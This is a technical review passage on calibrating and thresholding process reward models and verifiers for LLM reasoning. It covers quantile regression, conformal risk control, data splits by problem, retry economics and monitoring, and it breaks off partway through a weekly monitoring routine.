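Many systems treat a PRM's score as the chance that the generator will go on to reach the right answer, but that chance depends on the generator. After the line 8 − 3 = 5 in the pen problem, a strong generator might reach $120 in 95% of its attempts and a weak one in 60%. The PRM's input is the same in both cases and doesn't identify the generator, so one score cannot be calibrated for both.

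Park and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores with the actual success rates of six generators. They cut solutions at intermediate steps, had the generator finish each one several times, and compared the share of successes with the PRM's score. The scores were mostly too high. The test problems came from MATH-500, which resembles the calibration data, and from the 60 harder problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, which do not.

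The table shows the ECE before and after their repair. For AIME, it also shows the average calibration error (ACE), which weights every bin of scores equally, however few solutions the bin contains.

| Generator | ECE, MATH-500 | ECE, AIME | ACE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.492 → 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.458 → 0.399 |
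| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.394 → 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.389 → 0.283 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.361 → 0.157 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.368 → 0.126 |

Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate success most for weak generators and for hard, unfamiliar problems. The MATH-500 results fit the claim about weak generators. The original error was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 23% of the problems, and smallest for Qwen2.5-7B, which solves 80%. On AIME, whether weaker generators have larger errors depends on the measure. The two Llama models have the largest ACE, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the best of the six models on AIME, has the largest ECE.

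#### Repair by rollouts and quantile regression

The repair collects new evidence about the generator instead of rescaling the old scores:

1. The generator writes eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. At every step of every solution, it writes eight continuations, called rollouts. The share that reaches the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point.
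3. The researchers fine-tune a small part of the PRM to predict this share from the problem and the partial solution. The PRM now gives three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

A quantile describes how uncertain the prediction is. If the 10% quantile is 0.3, the real chance of success should fall below 0.3 for about one in ten such partial solutions. For a predicted quantile r at level β and a measured share p, the loss is

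β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.1 too high adds 0.09 to the loss, while one that is 0.1 too low adds 0.01. Training therefore pushes this output down until it is too high only about a tenth of the time, which gives a cautious estimate for use in a gate. The table above uses the middle output, the median.

The fine-tuned PRM can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Unlike a rescaling function, it takes the problem and the steps so far as input, so it can give different corrections to two partial solutions with the same original score.

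The repair greatly lowered the ECE on AIME, even though the calibration problems were easier. However, Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a PRM that has learned to predict almost no success for this generator gets a tiny ECE without scoring individual steps well. The ACE is more informative here, and for Llama-3.1-8B it only fell from 0.458 to 0.399. That generator's low ECE means that the common scores are now about right, so the large errors must lie in bins with few solutions. Since it solves under 3% of the problems, those bins probably hold the high scores, which are the ones a gate would accept. On MATH-500, the ACE rose slightly for two generators, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

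At 20 steps per solution, the procedure needs about 640,000 continuations, all on problems with known answers. Each estimate from eight continuations is still rough, with a standard error of up to 0.18. The results apply only to the generator that wrote the continuations, so a new generator requires a new set.

Park and colleagues also showed how miscalibration affects a system that uses the PRM's score for a question to decide how many attempts to draw, up to 64. With the original scores, the system drew about one attempt per MATH-500 problem whichever generator it used, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 22.8% accuracy, no better than with a single attempt. With the repaired scores, it drew 41 attempts on average and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it got from always drawing 64. On AIME, the system used 91% to 100% of the maximum attempts with the repaired scores, which saved little computation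 but was reasonable because the generators rarely solved those problems.

A second PRM in the same study, ReasonEval-7B, had the opposite weakness. Its original scores were fairly well calibrated, but they ranked solutions badly. Using it to choose the best of 64 solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 62.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt. Improving the calibration of such a PRM would not make it a useful verifier.

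#### Optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) aims to remove two drawbacks of quantile regression. The designer must choose the quantile levels before training, and the outputs can contradict each other. For example, the model might predict 0.70 for the 80% quantile and 0.65 for the 90% quantile, even though a higher quantile can't have a lower value.

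The optimal transport method learns the whole quantile curve at once. Optimal transport finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, this means keeping them in order, with the lowest going to the lowest and the highest to the highest. The resulting map therefore takes any level between 0 and 1 to the matching quantile and never falls as the level rises. A neural network adjusts the map to the PRM's hidden state, so different partial solutions get different curves. The training data again come from rollouts.

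Ma and colleagues report that their method is better calibrated than both the original scores and quantile regression, provided that the PRM already ranks solutions reliably. A designer could get a 5% quantile from their model without retraining it. In one of their AIME tests, quantile regression lost accuracy sharply when the system relied on levels above 80%, while the new method's accuracy fell more gradually.

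Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression fits a single linear layer to stored hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned parts of the PRM itself, so the comparison is not quite a test against the original repair. Ma and colleagues also used the average of the curve as the score for their own method but the median for quantile regression. The average is better for minimising squared error, so this could favour their method on the Brier score. They drew their calibration data from a subset of MATH-500, so AIME is the cleaner test of unseen problems.

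#### Bayesian belief

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. Let r be the score, q₁ the chance of success for the generator that wrote the training continuations, and q₂ the chance for the generator now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first part of the error is the PRM's own mistake, and the second comes from the change of generator. If the PRM predicts a 0.85 chance of success, but the old generator would succeed 80% of the time and the new one 50%, then the total error is 0.35, of which 0.05 is the PRM's mistake and 0.30 comes from the change.

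The effects of unfamiliar problems and of a different model writing the continuations were measured separately on problems with images. With the original continuations, errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger for Geometry3K, a set left out of training. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones.

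BayesianPRM takes a weighted average of scores from several PRMs. A small network first gives more weight to the PRMs it predicts will be most reliable for the partial solution at hand. It learns this from how well each PRM predicted success counts on held-out data. A second step multiplies each weight by e^(−r/β), where r is that PRM's score, so lower scores count for more. For example, if three equally weighted PRMs give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, their average is 0.63, and the second step with β = 0.5 lowers it to 0.56.

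Qiao and colleagues report more accurate scores on several image-reasoning benchmarks. But the second step can only choose among the PRMs' scores. If all three give 0.9, the result is 0.9, however weak the new generator is. The PRMs learn from the same continuations, so they could easily share the overestimate that a change of generator causes. The second step also uses no information about the new generator, which rollouts would supply.

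### Moving between model families

Althoubi also tested whether the combined score of six signals, fitted on one family of generators, still works on another. The tests used only the four benchmarks outside the fitting data, so the problems were new even when the score was tested on the same family it was fitted on.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.148 | 0.819 |
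| Gemma-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.343 | 0.837 |
| Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | 0.142 | 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.264 | 0.813 |
| Olmo-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.097 | 0.870 |
| Olmo-3 | Qwen3 | 0.152 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | Gemma-3 | 0.189 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3 | Olmo-3 | 0.097 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.099 | 0.843 |

Scores fitted on one model family mostly still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones when tested on another. Five of the six transferred scores had an AUROC within 0.033 of the score fitted on the tested family. Calibration transferred much less reliably. On Olmo-3's solutions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 with a score fitted on Olmo-3 and 0.343 with one fitted on Gemma-3, which means the Gemma-3 score's predicted probabilities differed from actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

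The transfer with the worst calibration, from Gemma-3 to Olmo-3, still ranked solutions well, while the transfer with the worst ranking, from Gemma-3 to Qwen3, had an ordinary ECE. A designer who checks only the AUROC after changing generators could therefore miss the larger problem, which is poor calibration. But transfer does not always harm calibration, since the score fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated for Olmo-3 as the score fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

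The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models may explain this pattern, since Gemma-3 has no reasoning training, Olmo-3 has it, and Qwen3 includes both modes. One possible cause is length, because the Olmo-3 models wrote about ten times as many tokens per problem as the Gemma-3 models. If training on Gemma-3 produced a score that is lower for long solutions, that score could be too low for nearly every Olmo-3 solution without much changing their order. This is a guess, because the ECE does not show whether the scores were too high or too low.

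Staying within one family did not guarantee good calibration either. On GPQA-Diamond alone, the ECE for Gemma-3-27B reached 0.356. When Zhang and colleagues moved their probes from MATH to AIME, the probes likewise kept most of their AUROC but lost much of their calibration.

### Splitting the data by problem

A badly chosen test set can hide all of these failures. Suppose a designer has ten attempts at each of 100 problems and puts a random tenth of the attempts into the test set. For almost every test attempt, the training set then contains several labelled attempts at the same problem, which a verifier can exploit.

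A verifier can memorise how often the generator solved each training question. In the invented population of easy and hard problems, this works about as well as recognising the type of problem, with an AUROC of about 0.90. On new questions, the verifier has no such record. It might rely on the most similar training question instead. If that similarity is unrelated to difficulty, the verifier will give a score of 0.9 to solutions for a random half of the new questions and 0.1 to the rest. Half of the solutions in each group are right, so the AUROC is 0.5, the ECE is 0.40 and the Brier score is 0.41. Scoring every solution 0.5 would give a better Brier score of 0.25.

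The verifier can also memorise the answer. If the training set has six attempts at the pen problem that end in $120, all labelled right, and three that end in $144, all labelled wrong, the verifier can learn to accept any attempt that ends in $120. It will then sort further attempts at this problem perfectly without checking the steps. Its within-problem AUROC will be 1, so this measure, which exposes verifiers that recognise only difficulty, won't detect the memorisation.

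Bulut showed on real data how well the results of other attempts at the same problem predict whether an attempt is correct. A random split puts these results into the training set.

The remedy is to keep all attempts at a problem, and all reworded versions of it, in the same part of the data. A designer needs three parts, one for training the verifier, one for fitting any rescaling function and one for testing. The second is easy to overlook, but if the designer fits a temperature on new attempts at the training problems, the memorised scores of 0.9 and 0.1 look correct and the temperature stays near 1. Fitting it on unseen problems would give a temperature high enough to push every score towards 0.5.

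Splitting the data by problem still tests only new problems of the same kind. To test a larger change in the problems, the designer has to hold out a whole subject, difficulty level or generator, as Park and colleagues did with AIME.

Treating attempts at the same problem as independent also makes error bars too narrow. Althoubi therefore computes uncertainty by resampling problems instead of solutions. Each model in that study wrote eight solutions to each of 1,171 problems, for a total of 9,368. If all eight attempts at a problem always had the same outcome, the error bars would need to be 2.8 times as wide as those computed from 9,368 independent solutions.

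### What learning theory can guarantee

All of these repairs aim at scores that are right on average, but some designers need a verifier that never accepts a wrong trace. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how much data is needed to learn such a verifier. In the paper's model, a verifier reads a trace step by step and either accepts all of it or identifies the first faulty step. The designer starts with a set H of candidate verifiers and assumes one of them is perfect.

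The weakest guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the training data. The designer picks any candidate that makes no mistake on m labelled traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further traces is at most ε if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidates, 369 traces are enough to be 99% confident that any candidate that makes no errors on them has an error rate of at most 5%. A candidate with an error rate above 5% has at most a 0.95³⁶⁹ chance of making no errors on the traces, about six in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them makes no errors is below 1%.

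This guarantee fails as soon as a generator reacts to the verifier. For example, if the verifier rejects the third step, the generator rewrites it and tries again. The verifier's feedback has shaped the new trace, so it no longer comes from the original source.

#### Rejecting every wrong trace

Balcan and colleagues therefore also studied a stronger goal, in which the verifier must reject every wrong trace for a problem, regardless of its source. The amount of data needed depends on how many correct traces a problem has.

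If a problem has only a few correct traces and the designer has all of them, every other trace is an example of an error. The same formula applies, counting problems instead of traces. On at least 95% of new problems from the same source, the verifier accepts all the listed traces and nothing else. The drawback is that the verifier rejects any valid solution that takes an unlisted route.

If problems have many correct traces and the designer sees one random example per problem, the safe method is to accept a trace only when every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. The perfect candidate always fits the data, so this method never accepts a wrong trace. This holds even for unfamiliar problems, as long as the perfect candidate is perfect on them too. In that case, a shift in the problems can only make the verifier reject more correct traces.

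This requires a much larger training set. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows with the number of candidate verifiers, |H|, rather than with its logarithm. This happens when each candidate rejects one small group of traces and accepts all others, so each correct trace rules out only one candidate. Balcan and colleagues show that for such a set of a million candidates, 250,000 examples are not enough, because any method that accepts at least half of the right traces would still accept a wrong one with a probability of at least one third.

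Choosing among candidates takes far less data when the set of candidates is more structured. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference and each candidate permits a different subset of them, giving about a million candidates. Each correct trace shows that all the rules it uses are permitted, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of rules rather than the number of candidates.

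The assumption that some candidate verifier is perfect is hard to meet for a neural network that reads ordinary prose. Nobody can confirm that some setting of its weights judges every proof correctly, and there is no practical way to check that all settings that fit the data agree. The results are therefore more useful as a guide to what is difficult than as a guarantee for a real verifier.

#### Generators that react to the verifier

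In the later paper *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed source. Problems and traces can arrive in any order, including one shaped by the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, and the researchers count the verifier's mistakes over the whole sequence. As before, one of the candidate verifiers must be perfect.

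If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step may have to reject 999,999 right ones first. Between these extremes, the designer can allow a fixed number of wrong acceptances. For a million candidates, their bound gives these limits:

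| Wrong acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of either kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Most of the cost of perfection therefore comes from the step between one wrong acceptance and none.

Balcan and colleagues then use such a verifier to improve a weak generator. The generator proposes one step at a time, retrying each step until the verifier accepts it or the attempts run out. A generator with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes only 0.1% of ten-step solutions correctly, but with this help it can succeed on most problems. The chance of a wrong final trace depends only on the verifier's wrong acceptances, while wrong rejections make the system answer "I don't know" more often. The result requires that problems come from a fixed source and that, on most of them, the generator has at least some minimum chance of a right next step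 after any correct partial solution it has produced.

The verifier must be trained on data from its own interactions with the generator, because recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier can be much less useful. In one counterexample, the generator behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a right step, after which it often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so the wrong step is practically absent from the recordings and the verifier isn't trained to reject it. Stored solutions can still supply the labels if the designer has every correct trace for each training problem, but the partial solutions being labelled must come from the generator working with the imperfect verifier.

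## Setting the threshold and acting on a rejection

A verifier's score has to lead to a decision, and the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and r the cost of rejecting a right one. If the scores are calibrated, accepting a solution with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s)a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of sr. Accepting is cheaper when

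s > a/(a + r).

The threshold is 0.9 if a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, and 0.75 if it is three times as bad.

The formula changes if every rejected answer goes to a person, because the review costs the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If a review costs h and always finds the right answer, the gate should accept when (1 − s)a < h, or s > 1 − h/a. If a review costs $5 and accepting a wrong answer costs $50, the threshold is again 0.9.

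If the scores are not calibrated, the designer can still use labelled solutions to compute the total penalty at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented solutions: 400 with a score of 0.95, 200 with 0.85, 150 with 0.70, 100 with 0.50 and 150 with 0.20. The scores in this example are calibrated, and each wrong rejection has a penalty of 1.

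| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Precision | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Total cost, a = 9 | Total cost, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 95.0% | 20 | 355 | 535 | 415 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 91.7% | 50 | 185 | 635 | 335 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 87.3% | 95 | 80 | 935 | 365 |
| 0.50 | 85% | 82.9% | 145 | 30 | 1,335 | 465 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 73.5% | 265 | 0 | 2,385 | 795 |

The formula correctly predicts which rows have the lowest loss. Only solutions with a score of 0.95 are worth accepting when a is 9, but those with a score of 0.85 are also worth accepting when a is 3.

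Some targets force any gate to reject a lot. Suppose a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of the accepted ones may be. Even a perfect verifier, which rejects only wrong answers, must then reject at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all answers, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out. In the table, μ is 26.5%, so 95% precision requires rejecting at least 22.6%. The invented verifier has to reject 60% because it can't separate right from wrong answers perfectly.

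A better score can therefore make a gate much more useful at the same error limit. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With errors limited to 10% of accepted answers, a gate using average token likelihood could accept only 0.9% of answers. Having the model verify its own answers raised this to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, however, self-verification did worse than a score based on total likelihood.

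### Conformal guarantees

A threshold may have worked on past problems partly by luck. Conformal methods account for this and give a guarantee that holds even with a small labelled sample. They require the labelled problems and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from a single source meet this condition.

Split conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) summarises the standard procedure. For a multiple-choice test with 99 labelled problems and a 10% error limit, it works as follows:

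1. Set the 99 problems aside, so that neither the generator nor the verifier trains on them.
2. For each one, record how implausible the verifier finds the correct answer, for example 1 minus the probability it assigns to that answer.
3. Sort these values and take number ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.9⌉, the 90th smallest, as the cutoff.
4. On a new problem, keep every option whose implausibility is at or below the cutoff.

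The new problem's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains it at least 90% of the time. Suppose the cutoff is 0.70, and the verifier gives the pen problem's options probabilities of 0.50 for $120, 0.40 for $144, 0.06 for $96 and 0.04 for $192. The set is then {$120, $144}. A gate could accept an answer only when it is the only one in the set, and send other problems, like this one, to a person. The gate would then accept a wrong answer only when the set leaves out the right one, which happens on at most 10% of all problems.

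Open-ended questions have no list of options to test. Conformal risk control avoids this difficulty by setting the acceptance threshold directly. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, apply it to single answers from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, working under strict token limits. Their score measures how improbable the model found the most surprising tenth of the tokens in its final write-up, so a low score means confidence. With 300 labelled problems and a target of 6.5%, the procedure is:

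1. Generate and grade one answer to each problem.
2. Compute (300 + 1) × 0.065 = 19.6 and round down to 19.
3. Sort the wrong answers from most to least confident, and use the score of the 19th as the cutoff. If there are fewer than 19 wrong answers, accept everything.
4. On new problems, accept only answers with a score strictly below the cutoff.

The gate accepts at most 18 wrong answers in the labelled set. If it accepts a wrong answer to a new problem, that answer must be among the 19 most confident wrong answers in the combined set of 301 problems. The new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the chance that the gate accepts a wrong answer to it is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

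#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 6.5% target for wrong accepted answers is a share of all problems, including those that the gate rejects. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered Omni-MATH competition problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Without the gate, 38.8% of the problems had right answers and 41.8% had wrong ones. The gate accepted right answers to 18.0% of the problems and wrong answers to 6.5%. It met its target exactly, yet more than a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. The gate removed most of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones.

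The guarantee also holds only on average over possible labelled samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can give poor results even when the average is fine. The measured error met the target in 28 of Chen and Li's 36 tests with matching calibration data. They also split a pool of 600 coding problems into calibration and test halves 2,000 times. The error averaged 6.3%, just under the 6.5% target, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points across splits. Some of that variation comes from the limited size of the test halves.

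The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular problem or type of problem. If easy and hard problems are equally common, a gate could meet a 6.5% target by accepting wrong answers on 1% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones.

### When the problems or prompts change

Chen and Li tested a cutoff set on one group of mathematics problems by applying it to harder ones. On the first group, DAPO, Qwen3.5-4B made so few errors that the procedure accepted every valid answer. On the harder Omni-MATH, the same rule accepted all of the model's additional errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) changed the prompt but kept the same questions. The table gives error rates from both studies, and those for Qwen3.5-4B are shares of all problems.

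| Generator | Change | Before | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4,000 tokens | Harder problems | 5.0% | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8,000 tokens | Harder problems | 6.3% | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal prompt | 7.7% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt asking for reasoning | 7.7% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Prompt asking for reasoning | 7.3% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

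An old threshold can also be too strict. With the reasoning prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.5% of questions under the old threshold, compared with 64.0% after recalibration.

The direction of the error depends largely on whether the new problems are harder. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) moved thresholds for reasoning verifiers between benchmarks. The error rate among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Kotte found a similar pattern in short-answer and information-extraction tasks. With a target error rate of 10% among accepted outputs, static thresholds failed on 14 of 16 transfers to datasets where the models were wrong at least 40% of the time.

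The same questions can become harder when their context changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested models under social pressure to agree with others. With a threshold set on ordinary prompts, the system acted on wrong answers 12.1% of the time. Recalibrating on prompts that included the pressure cut this to 2.6%.

The way a system selects answers can break the guarantee too. *Certified by Abstention* found that when a system picked the highest-scoring of several attempts, the error rose with the number of attempts and exceeded the target for several signals. A threshold set on single attempts does not guarantee the error rate in this case, or when the system retries until the verifier accepts. The designer should run the whole procedure on each calibration problem and label the final answer. A new generator also requires new calibration data.

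### How many labelled answers a threshold needs

Suppose a gate accepts n independent answers and a person finds no errors among them. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate,

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong takes 59 acceptances without an error, and to show that at most 1% are wrong takes 299. If the gate accepts 40% of solutions, a random sample of about 148 would contain the 59.

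A test that allows no errors will reject many good gates. A gate with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of making 59 acceptances without an error. Allowing some errors requires a larger sample but gives such a gate a better chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Acceptances needed to show at most 5% error | Chance that a gate with 2% error passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

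Small samples can make a gate look better than it is. The 91.4% precision that Saldivar and Slivinski measured for Theoria comes from 105 certified answers, and its 95% interval runs from 84.5% to 95.4%. On a set of 65 GPQA-Diamond questions, Theoria's precision was 97.1%, but the lower end of the interval was 85.1%.

#### Trying several thresholds

A designer who tests many thresholds on the same data may find one that passes by luck. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tests 19 thresholds fixed in advance and divides the allowed 10% chance of a false pass equally among them. For a 5% error target, this division raises the minimum number of error-free acceptances needed to pass from 45 to 103. The method uses the lowest threshold that passes, and answers nothing if none does. Kotte instead starts with the strictest threshold, moves down the list and stops at the first failure, which makes dividing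 the allowed chance unnecessary.

Limiting errors among accepted answers takes much more data than limiting them among all problems. With ten thresholds and the same 10% allowance, Chen and Li needed at least 44 accepted answers, all correct, to show that the error rate was at most 10%. On Omni-MATH, they tried to certify 18 combinations of model and token limit at each of four error limits, from 10% to 30%. Only three of the 72 attempts succeeded, all at the 30% limit.

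Unlabelled data can set only the acceptance rate. *Look Before You Leap* (Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unlabelled prompts to choose a threshold for accepting short passages of reasoning as the model writes them. Controlling the share accepted helps to plan computation or staff time, but it doesn't measure how many of the accepted passages are right.

#### Several answers to one problem

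The 3/n rule assumes independent answers, so several attempts at one problem count for less, just like correlated votes in a panel of judges. With m attempts at each problem and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, N attempts are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten attempts at each of 100 problems, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 1,000/5.5, or about 180. With no errors among them, the upper bound is therefore about 1.6%, not 0.3%. Further attempts at the same 100 problems could never raise the effective number above 200. One attempt at each of 200 different problems would be worth as much and need only 200 labels.

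### When a retry pays

A gate can respond to a rejection by having the generator try again and returning the new answer. This repairs some wrong answers and damages some right ones. Suppose the verifier flags N answers with precision π, meaning that a share π of them are wrong. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that it damages. The number of right answers changes by

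N × [πR − (1 − π)D],

which is positive only if

π > D/(R + D).

If a retry is a fresh attempt that is right with probability p, then R = p and D = 1 − p, so the precision must exceed 1 − p. This means a retry helps only if the flagged answers are right less often than new attempts at the same problems would be.

Hegde derived this rule and measured both rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, using the detector that reads only the question and trace. Retrying the 540 answers it flagged repaired 58 of the 473 wrong ones (12.3%) and damaged 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%). The break-even precision is therefore 0.746/(0.123 + 0.746), or 85.9%. The detector's precision was slightly higher, at 87.6%, and retrying produced a net gain of eight questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance.

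Hegde then estimated what would happen if one part of the system improved and the others stayed the same.

| Change | Net gain in questions | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.6 points |
| Retries damage no right answers | 58 | 4.4 points |
| Perfect detector, still 540 flags | 66 | 5.0 points |
| Repair rate doubles to 24.5% | 66 | 5.0 points |
| Perfect detector, flags all 952 wrong answers | 117 | 8.9 points |
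| Repair rate of 50% | 187 | 14.1 points |

Even a perfect detector would add only about five points with the same number of retries. These estimates assume that the errors a better detector flags would be just as easy to repair, which may not be true. The low repair rate may be specific to this weak model. At most 16% of its failures had a correct beginning to build on, so most retries had to solve the whole problem again.

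#### Supplying the right fact

Errors are much easier to repair when the verifier can give the generator the correct information. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (July 2026), Polat, Kurban and colleagues tested a verifier that looks up claims such as molecular formulas in scientific databases. If a claim is wrong, the generator receives the correct value and writes a new answer. This repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, and the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

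The final answers did not improve at first. On 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Regeneration fixed 28% of the errors that had carried through to a final answer and broke 8% of the right answers. These rates cover all such answers, flagged or not, so they are not the R and D of Hegde's rule, but the same reasoning applies. At these rates, regeneration breaks even only if carried-through errors are at least 29% (0.08/0.28) as common as right answers. Here they were 11% as common, affecting 9% of answers, while 83% were right.

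In an audit of 205 flags from the verifier, 203 concerned claims that had no effect on the final answer. When Polat and colleagues added a check on the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%. Almost all of the gain came from one model, Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy rose from 73% to 100%.

Polat and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is the bottleneck, while Hegde concludes that repairing them is. Their conclusions probably differ because the generator receives different information after a rejection. Polat and colleagues added a detector that could flag suspicious formation energies but not supply the right values. It caught up to 95% of the errors, but accuracy did not improve, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were right. Asking the models to criticise their own answers without tools made them less accurate on this kind of claim, breaking 55 right answers and fixing 35 wrong ones.

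### Choosing what to do with doubtful answers

More checking can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so it helps to check selectively. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, trained a small model to predict which of Qwen3-4B's answers would benefit from verification. Qwen3-4B then verifies its own answer with at least two specific checks and changes it if they fail. They compared selective verification with verifying every answer and with doubling the token limit for the first attempt.

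| Policy | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per problem | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Verify every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Verify selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| Allow a longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Selective verification turned right answers wrong on 1.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.2% when the model verified every answer. But a longer first attempt was about as accurate and used fewer tokens, because many of the original failures came from running out of space. On GSM8K, the model ran out of space on only 38 of 1,319 problems. Verification raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%, but on the rest it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, verifying every answer lowered accuracy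 from 76.5% to 72.3%.

On MATH-500, a simple rule based on features such as whether the first attempt hit its token limit scored within 0.4 points of the trained model. A designer should therefore set a sensible token limit first, then check whether selective verification still helps.

When an answer remains doubtful, the gate can compare the expected losses of its options. Suppose a doubtful answer has a 60% chance of being right. Returning a wrong answer incurs a loss of 10, and returning no answer incurs a loss of 3. A fresh attempt adds a loss of 0.1 and has a 70% chance of being right. Human review adds a loss of 2 and ends in a wrong answer 5% of the time. A second verifier adds a loss of 0.1 and has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7.

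| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Return the answer anyway | 4.0 |
| Retry and return the new answer | 3.1 |
| Return no answer | 3.0 |
| Ask a person | 2.5 |
| Use a second verifier, and ask a person only if it rejects | 2.15 |

The last option is cheapest because the second verifier accepts 66% of these answers, so a person reviews only 34%. Wrong acceptances cost 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2, reviews cost 0.34 × 2.5 = 0.85, and the verifier itself costs 0.1. This assumes the second verifier is as accurate on answers the first one flagged as doubtful as it is on others. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, asking a person straight away could be cheaper. Abstaining becomes more attractive when reviewers are busy or a missing answer does little harm.

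### Monitoring the gate in use

Once the gate is in use, someone has to keep checking both accepted and rejected answers. Labels on accepted answers measure precision, but they don't show how many right answers the gate rejects. Kotte also proves that with only these labels, no method that ever accepts anything can guarantee a limit on the error rate of accepted answers when the problems can change arbitrarily. After a change, such a gate can't accept anything without risking errors at an unknown rate.

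A practical routine could run every week:

1. Record the generator version, prompt, type of problem, score and action for every answer.
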